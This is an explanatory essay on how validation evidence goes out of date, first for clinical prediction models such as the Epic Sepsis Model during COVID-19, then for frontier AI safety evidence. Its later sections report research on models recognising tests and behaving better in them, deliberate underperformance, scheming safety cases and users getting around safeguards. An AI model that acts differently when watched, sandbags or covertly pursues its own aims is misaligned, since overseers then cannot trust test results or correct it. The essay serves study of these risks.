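Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems and used at hundreds of US hospitals, updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Many hospitals alert staff when the score reaches 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

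Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts between November 2019 and April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
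| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients with an alert had begun to rise a week before the total number of alerts did, because the fall in patient numbers at first kept the total from rising.

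The study did not measure the model's accuracy, and sicker patients may explain the rise. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have triggered 953 alerts a day, which is 14% of patients. The other 410 alerts a day need another explanation. The new patients may have been more seriously ill, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. In that case the model could have been as accurate as before. Alternatively, COVID-19 may have produced high scores in patients without sepsis, which would be concept shift.

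Even correct alerts may have been of limited use. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

### A model that was weak before the pandemic

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the same model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) but still triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only 12% of patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so staff had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case.

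Much of the gap between the two AUROCs seems to come from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already suspected sepsis and ordered them. Such a prediction looks accurate but comes too late to help. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not clinically meaningful. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

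A low AUROC can also mean that a model has helped, as van Amsterdam and colleagues argue, but that probably explains little of the low AUROC here. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not already treated in time, so its alerts could have changed the outcome for few patients.

Some of the weakness could also have been drift, since Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic fitted the model to data from 2013 to 2015. But the model already had a poor AUROC of 0.63 in 2019, before COVID-19, so the pandemic cannot be the main reason it performed badly. The pandemic did make the model more of a burden on staff. If 12% of alerts were correct both before and after the first cases, false alerts at the 24 hospitals would have risen from about 8 to about 18 per 100 patients a day. Staff who see that many false alerts may start to ignore all alerts, which is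 known as alert fatigue.

The model's accuracy may also have fallen, because the first wave made many hospitals' patients sicker. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. Results also varied widely before any shock. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in different tests of the first version.

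### The replacement model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version is trained on each hospital's own data, whereas the first used the same weights everywhere. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

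The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts for the same patient reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders. A patient whose organs are failing for another reason may then count as a sepsis case, which makes the false alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. However, the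 hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

The tests began as soon as each health system switched to the new version and lasted from two months to about a year and a half. They measured the accuracy of a freshly fitted model, but the published results are totals for each health system's whole test period, so they don't show whether accuracy declined during that time. As of August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

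### Stable rankings at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Germany. The researchers fitted the models to earlier years and tested them, unchanged, on data up to 2021. None of the AUROCs changed significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, possibly because the hospitals defined kidney injury by laboratory values, while the other two diagnoses came from discharge codes, which depend on how staff record diagnoses.

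These results are weaker evidence against a pandemic effect than they appear. The researchers ran the models on old data from the end of each patient's stay, when the records contained far more information than in the first hours of an illness. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, whose models they were testing. They also reported results by year, which can hide a brief change. If the alert rate had doubled from 12% to 24% for six weeks and then returned to normal, the rate for the year would have been only about 13.4%.

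The community hospital's sepsis model also triggered alerts for a gradually increasing share of patients: 11.9% in 2018, 13.1% in 2019, 14.7% in 2020 and 17.2% in 2021. This 45% increase began before the pandemic. The share of patients with sepsis was about 1.7% in both 2018 and 2021, so nearly all the additional alerts were false. The researchers think alerts probably increased because patients' records had come to contain more observations. The specialist centre's alert rate stayed close to 13%.

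The study nevertheless concluded that the models had remained equally useful, because their net benefit had not changed significantly. Net benefit per patient is

(correct alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients,

where t is the risk at which an alert seems worthwhile. The community hospital's threshold for sepsis was 2.67%, which makes one correct alert worth about 36 false ones. The increase from 2018 to 2021 was about 53 alerts per 1,000 patients, which by this formula costs no more than missing 1.5 cases. That may be a fair price for one extra alert considered alone, but the formula leaves out alert fatigue. It treats the thousandth false alert like the first, even if nurses have stopped reading them by then.

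### Four unchanged systems over two years

The German models ran on stored records, but in *Validation is not enough*, Georgy Kopanitsa followed four systems that doctors were using in one large healthcare organisation, for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody refitted the systems or changed their thresholds in that time. The table gives his results for the test before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

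| System and what it predicts | Time until outcomes are known | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: an adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

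The calibration slope is the multiplier d from the slope adjustment of clinical risk scores. It is ideally 1, and it is lower if the predictions are too extreme. About 9% of the cases that System A assessed ended in a transfer to intensive care. If a prediction of 9% is still correct, a slope of 0.71 means patients with a predicted risk of 50% have an actual risk of about 34%, and those with a predicted risk of 1% have one of about 2%. A ward that reviews everyone above a fixed threshold would then review too many or too few patients.

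In Systems A and B, the slope fell too far in the first six months for chance to be a likely explanation, while the fall in AUROC was small enough to be noise. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem later. In System D, by contrast, the AUROC fell by 0.03 over the same period, and the change in slope was within the margin of error.

### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also examined whether calibration changed along with the mix of patients or with signs of late or missing data. In System A, when the share of missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, the calibration slope was lower by 0.42 standard deviations. The figure was 0.35 for late data and only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for changes in patients' demographics. Across all four systems, missing inputs had the expected relation to calibration, while demographics had no clear relation to it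 in any of them.

In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not completed. Missing inputs can mislead a model when the reason they are missing changes. If doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them, a model learns that patients without a result are usually at low risk. If the laboratory then slows down, patients without a result will include very sick people whose samples are still waiting, and the model will underestimate their risk. Comparing patients' ages and illnesses before and after the slowdown would not reveal the problem, because the patients are the same.

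A hospital can count missing inputs immediately but has to wait for outcomes, and the wait can matter more than the number of patients. System D made roughly 3,000 to 4,000 predictions a month, and about 12% of the outcomes were adverse, so less than three weeks of predictions would include the 200 adverse outcomes needed for a reasonable check of calibration. But hospital staff then had to wait up to another 30 days to learn those outcomes. The heart units that used EuroSCORE learned outcomes quickly but had too few deaths for such a check.

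Kopanitsa therefore recommends using missing and late inputs as an early warning, and outcomes as later confirmation. His data support that order, but the study has major limitations. It covers a single organisation, has only one author, and found associations, which don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Two things that both get worse over two years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. He adjusted for time in his combined analysis and found that the inputs tended to change before or together with calibration, which makes coincidence less likely. A more serious problem for a warning system is that all four models deteriorated, so the study can't show how often missing inputs would give a false alarm by increasing while a model's predictions remained sound.

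### Detecting a shift without outcomes

Statistical tests can check more generally for changes in the data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) compares three such tests on medical images, none of which needs a diagnosis for the new images. One trains a second model to tell old images from new ones. If that model can also tell apart images it was not trained on, the two groups must differ in some way.

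A simulation in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows what this kind of test could have found. Their model predicts whether a child arriving at the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia will be admitted. The inputs changed little until 2021. From January 2022, when Western Australia had its largest wave of COVID-19, a second model could distinguish new arrivals from those of 2018–19 with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. In the same period, an admission model fitted only to 2018–19 data made much worse predictions. The second model would have given a useful warning, but one major change at one hospital can't establish how reliable such warnings are.

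A detected shift also does not prove harm. New scanners can make new images easy to tell apart from old ones without affecting a diagnosis. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* sensibly proposes using an uncertain alarm to decide when experts should label a sample of new cases, so that the hospital pays for this expensive work only when it has a reason to.

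Some tests can estimate what has changed. *Sequential label shift detection in classification data* describes a method for spotting outbreaks of dengue fever from a diagnostic model's predictions alone. The basic relation is

share of positive predictions = s × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the share of patients who have the disease, s is the share of those patients whom the model identifies, and f is the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. If s is 80% and f is 10%, then 17% of predictions are positive when 10% of patients have dengue. If positive predictions rise to 31%, the share with dengue must have risen to 30%.

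This works only if s and f stay the same, meaning that sick and healthy patients look as they did before. That condition probably failed for the Epic Sepsis Model in 2020. In the earlier Michigan data, the model triggered alerts for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. Even if every patient had sepsis, the alert rate would reach only 33%, or 1.8 times the usual 18%. At the 24 hospitals, the alert rate rose to 2.2 times its earlier level. The comparison is rough, because the Michigan figures count whole stays and the others count days, but it suggests that an increase in sepsis alone did not cause the rise.

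Tests of this kind cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. Someone has to look at outcomes to detect a change like the one that made the subprime default models inaccurate.

Unlabelled data also seem less useful for repairing a model than for detecting a problem. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a sepsis model fitted to intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than in its original period. In the same study, a model fitted to labelled data from 2008–2016 performed about as well as one that also used 1,500 unlabelled cases from the later period.

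### How often to retrain

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can refit its model. Williams and colleagues replayed arrivals in Perth from July 2019 to June 2024 to test ten refitting schedules. For each day, they added up the predicted probabilities to get an expected number of admissions and compared it with the actual number. For example, three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give 1.2 expected admissions.

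| Model retrained | AUROC | Average error in beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Every two weeks | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Every month | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.9 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Every year | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly retraining, and longer gaps were significantly worse. AUROC would have been a poor guide to this, because the model retrained every three years had the same AUROC as the one retrained every week but more than twice the error. Among the longer schedules, performance did not worsen quite steadily as the gap grew, probably because the results depend on whether a retraining date happened to fall before or after a large change.

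The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. The department sees about 187 children a day, and the hospital admits about 38 of them. If every prediction were too low by 0.052, the hospital would be almost ten beds short each day. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was wrong by an average of 10.6 beds a day, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. The model retrained every week was wrong by an average of 1.8.

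Retraining a model on last week's data is of limited help when this week is different. The weekly model had its largest average error, 5.0 beds, in the third quarter of 2021, when the number of arrivals varied more from day to day than in any other quarter.

Perth was also an easy place to retrain a model. Staff know within hours or days whether a child has been admitted, while doctors using Kopanitsa's System C may wait eight weeks for a diagnosis. A model retrained every month on those diagnoses would always be weeks out of date. The Perth predictions were meant for planning beds, not for deciding how to treat a child, so acting on them would not have changed the outcomes much.

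Sepsis alerts are meant to change outcomes, so when they work, they can distort the data used to check and retrain them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses one remedy, hiding the predictions for a random group of patients and measuring accuracy in that group. But once staff rely on the model, those patients may receive worse care. Retraining such a model on an automatic schedule could do damage, as in the earlier example of the kidney score refitted to patients it had helped to save.

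Computing time is a minor obstacle, since one round of retraining in Perth would take about five minutes on four specialised processors. Checking each new version is harder. Jenkins and colleagues argue that hospitals should validate the whole updating process, rather than each version it produces. The Perth simulation tests the process in this way, by measuring how well a retraining schedule works over five years.

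### What the FDA allows and asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer that changed such software often had to apply again, which made frequent retraining impractical. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final FDA guidance issued in August 2025, lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

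According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers labelling, quality controls and the changes that still need a new application. The guidance's recommendations are not binding. For devices in the strictest approval category, a change made under a plan is exempt from a further application only if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

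A US manufacturer of a model like Perth's could therefore plan to retrain it every month and state which tests each new version must pass. But these plans deal with changes to the model. The Epic Sepsis Model in spring 2020 and Kopanitsa's four systems stayed the same while the conditions they were used in changed, and no manufacturer could have listed the pandemic as a planned modification.

The FDA's position on monitoring devices in use is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and it put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal year 2026. On 1 October 2026 it moved the final version to the top tier for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according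 to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a separate consultation on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

Hospitals build many of the models they use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in 2026 that Congress should write separate rules for models developed in academic hospitals, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them like commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

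A single expiry date for all validation results would suit few of these models. In Perth, patients were still similar to those in the model's 2018–19 fitting data two and a half years later, but then one wave of infections changed the model's inputs. System A's calibration was measurably worse within six months, without any comparable shock. At the 24 US hospitals, the alert rate more than doubled within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, so even a monthly check could have come too late to spare nurses the extra alerts.

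## How evidence about AI safety goes out of date, 2023–2026

The sepsis model at the 24 US hospitals stayed the same in spring 2020, but its earlier record no longer showed how many alerts it would produce. Developers of large AI models also rely on earlier results, which can go out of date in the same way or because the developers keep changing the models, usually to make them more capable.

### Four kinds of evidence

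The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* follows a military standard in defining a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The argument no longer holds if either changes enough. Such an argument usually draws on tests of what the model can do, tests of its safeguards and experience of its use, and each of these also depends on conditions staying the same.

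| Evidence | What it can support | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model cannot do a dangerous task, such as helping to make a biological weapon | The model, the tools around it, and people's skill in drawing out its abilities |
| Test of safeguards | Refusals, filters and monitoring prevent harm | The safeguards, and the methods people use to get around them |
| Safety case | The system is safe enough for a stated use | Every assumption in the argument, including where and how people use the system |
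| Record of use without a serious incident | Serious failures are rare | The model, its users, its tasks and its access to other systems |

Capability tests check for dangerous abilities indirectly. As Barnett and Thiergart explain in *Declare and Justify* (2024), testers consider how a model could cause harm, design an easier task that any model capable of that harm should manage, and try to get the model to do it. If it fails, they infer that it can't do the dangerous task either. This inference is sound only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. If someone finds a better prompt or tool six months later, the conclusion may become wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

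If a model has been used a million times without a serious incident, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only uses like those in the record. If a company then lets the model make payments, there is no record yet for that task.

The kind of evidence developers need can also change. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that existing models lacked the abilities required for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to rule those risks out. It expected developers to need other arguments for more capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says the main alternatives are to argue that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

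### New tools around the same model

Companies rarely use a model without a scaffold, which is software that may give the model tools, break a job into steps, or pass parts of the job to several copies of the model. But most safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, send each question straight to the model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether benchmark scores carry over by giving six leading models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The study scored 60,112 answers for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two scaffolds lowered the average score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

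Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model, and combines the answers. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies were no longer answering the question on the test. The effect also differed greatly between models, so a company that knew only the average effect could not use it to correct its own model's score. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

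The way testers ask and score questions mattered more than the scaffolds did. One model scored 90% on a bias benchmark with answer options and 99% without them. Gringras attributes such gaps to measurement, not to a change in the model's safety, because a program reads off the chosen option while another AI model judges free text. Scoring refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have changed four of five findings. An update to the scoring software can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than last year's model, even if both give the same answers.

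The study is better evidence that safety scores are fragile than that scaffolds make models dangerous. It did not test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it tested. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately and should not base a release decision on a single combined score.

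For dangerous abilities, the main worry is that a new scaffold will let a model do something it could not do in the test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, says its testers try to include the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use with the model later. This keeps a result valid for longer, provided the testers' guesses about future tools are right.

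### Leaked questions and adapting users

A benchmark can go out of date without any change to the model or its tools. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One said that a question is valid only until someone shares it, because AI companies collect public text to train their models. He estimates an "expiration date" for each set of questions he publishes.

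Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of questions it has never seen, and 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked into its training data. If it has learned the safe response to all 300, it scores 86% on the benchmark. The measured failure rate falls from 20% to 14%, but the model still fails on 20% of new questions.

Questions can also lose relevance. The same developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A benchmark written before that advice became common would not test for it, even if none of its questions had leaked. Others mentioned saturation, where all models do so well on a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them.

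Only the developer who estimated expiry dates regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They said that updates cost too much or that nobody gave them a reason to update, and one didn't know whether anyone used his benchmark. We cannot tell how common this is from five people found mainly through the researchers' own contacts. The developers who worked in industry also said that safety decisions there rest on internal tests, which teams keep changing as they study user logs and attack their own systems. Companies' own evidence may therefore be more up to date than public benchmarks, but outsiders can rarely check it.

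Tests of safeguards go out of date when people learn to get around the safeguards. One of the five developers, who works on mental health, described "playing catch up" with online communities that find new ways to avoid filters for harmful content. Stelling and colleagues note that new methods of attack can require stronger safeguards even if the model's abilities stay the same.

A hundred failed attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only that the safeguards resist the methods those attackers knew. Once someone posts a method that works, thousands can copy it, so safeguard failures arrive together, like losses at banks that hold the same shares. The bound on clean records doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each trial is independent.

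Few researchers have studied how long such evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on checking AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It classed 105 as being about the agents' behaviour and only 14 as being about whether results stay valid over time.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a heart patient does not recover differently because researchers are validating a risk score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can detect tests in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each record's score was the share of answers that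 pointed to a test.

The AUROC of those scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Some of this skill may come from clues in writing style, because the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than other conversations, and the study's correction removes only part of that effect. The study asked the models to look for tests, and did not measure how often they do so unprompted or whether doing so changes their behavior.

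If models behave better in tests they recognise, test results can improve while behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, 1% of tests it mistakes for real tasks, and 0.1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate is 0.55%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.19%. The successor looks about three times as safe, although it still misbehaves in 1% of real tasks.

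Experiments differ on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and bias fell in almost all the models tested. The paper draws the reassuring conclusion that the models had probably not been treating the original prompts as tests, because the added sentence would have made no difference if they had.

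*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises three other studies. Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Deckenbach and colleagues found that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. Developers usually count such mentions, which would miss this effect.

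The evidence does not support a general correction for test results, but the problem has stopped at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical, biological and similar risks.

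### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
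2. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps hold, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it tried. The argument therefore doesn't require showing that the model has no such aims, which would be harder.

The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases show that one change can cause enormous damage if it passes ordinary checks, but because both were accidents, they don't show that a schemer would have escaped notice.

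The reviewers also thought the tests supported a narrower claim than DeepMind made. The results were moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly.

The second step of the argument fails only if a model gains both abilities, which gives the argument some margin of safety. Suppose each ability has a 10% chance of reaching the dangerous level within four months. If the two develop independently, the chance that both do is 1%. If the same improvements in training drive both, it could be as high as 10%. Assuming independence would be similar to the mistake UBS made when it trusted its super senior CDOs, which were safe only if mortgage pools failed separately.

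The abilities may well rise together, because DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve the skills they depend on. The reviewers point out that an AI agent is more useful when it is aware of its situation. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception draws on an understanding of what other people believe, which also helps in ordinary conversation. Until the next assessment, the developer is therefore working on improvements that would make its own safety argument false. Banks in 2007 were not trying to make markets more volatile, and surgeons were not trying to make EuroSCORE wrong, although better surgery did make it wrong.

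DeepMind's paper limited its claim to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They wanted the safety case to specify which model versions, uses and levels of ability it covers, and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Four months is also short compared with the time an outside review takes. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on this one for three months, so even if they had started on the day of publication, only a month would have remained when they finished. The four months, counted from publication, ended in September 2025, and the review appeared in April 2026. The review was partly an exercise in how to review such arguments, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. They praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning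 and tests, which outsiders could not otherwise have examined.

Google DeepMind has since changed its rules. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as exploratory and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including risks from use inside the company, but it has not stated how often. The assessment may consider the model's tendencies and the defences against it, so the company now has a procedure for when it can no longer argue that its models are unable to scheme.

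### Alert thresholds and the pace of progress

DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each one it sets an alert threshold, which should give warning if a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind also assumes in the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level.

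That assumption holds only if

critical level − alert threshold ≥ rate of improvement × time between tests.

Suppose the critical level is 100 points, models improve by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. The alert threshold then has to be 80 or lower. But if progress later speeds up, a model that scores just under 80 may have a successor above 100 before the next test.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About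 Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The table applies these figures to the invented threshold of 80.

| Pace compared with the past | Score after four months | Time until the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, no change | 100 | 4.0 months |
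| 1.1, lowest estimate | 102 | 3.6 months |
| 1.4, all companies' models included | 108 | 2.9 months |
| 1.9, main estimate | 118 | 2.1 months |
| 2.9, highest estimate | 138 | 1.4 months |

Under METR's main estimate, a buffer meant to last four months lasts about nine weeks. A company therefore should not set a buffer from the average pace of earlier years and leave it unchanged. The estimate does not show that any DeepMind model passed a critical level unnoticed, because METR studied Anthropic and used a general index of ability, and a particular dangerous ability may improve faster or slower than the index. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

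DeepMind's framework allows for this by letting the company test more often or move its thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer is too small. This works only if the company notices the change in time. In November 2026, METR published its main estimate of progress since October 2025. Anthropic may have known earlier, but the public waited about a year, three times as long as the buffer in the example.

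The pace may also depend on the models themselves. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If so, each more capable model shortens the time for which tests of earlier models remain informative about later ones. DeepMind's framework has a separate critical level for this effect, which a model reaches if its use accelerates AI progress "substantially" from historical rates. The framework does not specify whether a doubling would be enough.

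A large buffer does not help if people disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July 2026 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can reliably predict the gap between warning signs and a dangerous ability. If both come from the same underlying improvement, there may be no gap.

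### What should prompt a new test

A developer can retest a model after a fixed time, after a certain increase in computing power, when the model becomes more capable, or when something goes wrong, but each of these rules misses some kinds of change.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Nobody has to notice a change first | A sudden change soon after a test, like the rise in sepsis alerts within three weeks |
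| Computing power used in training | The developer knows it in advance | Better training methods, and new tools around an old model |
| Capability | It follows what arguments from inability depend on | New users, new attacks, and a model that does worse in tests than it could |
| Incident | It comes from real use | Any danger that has not yet caused visible harm |

METR's findings are a reason not to rely on growth in training compute alone to decide when to retest models. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. A company that retested only when its training compute had grown by a set amount would have tested about as often as before, although its models were improving about twice as fast.

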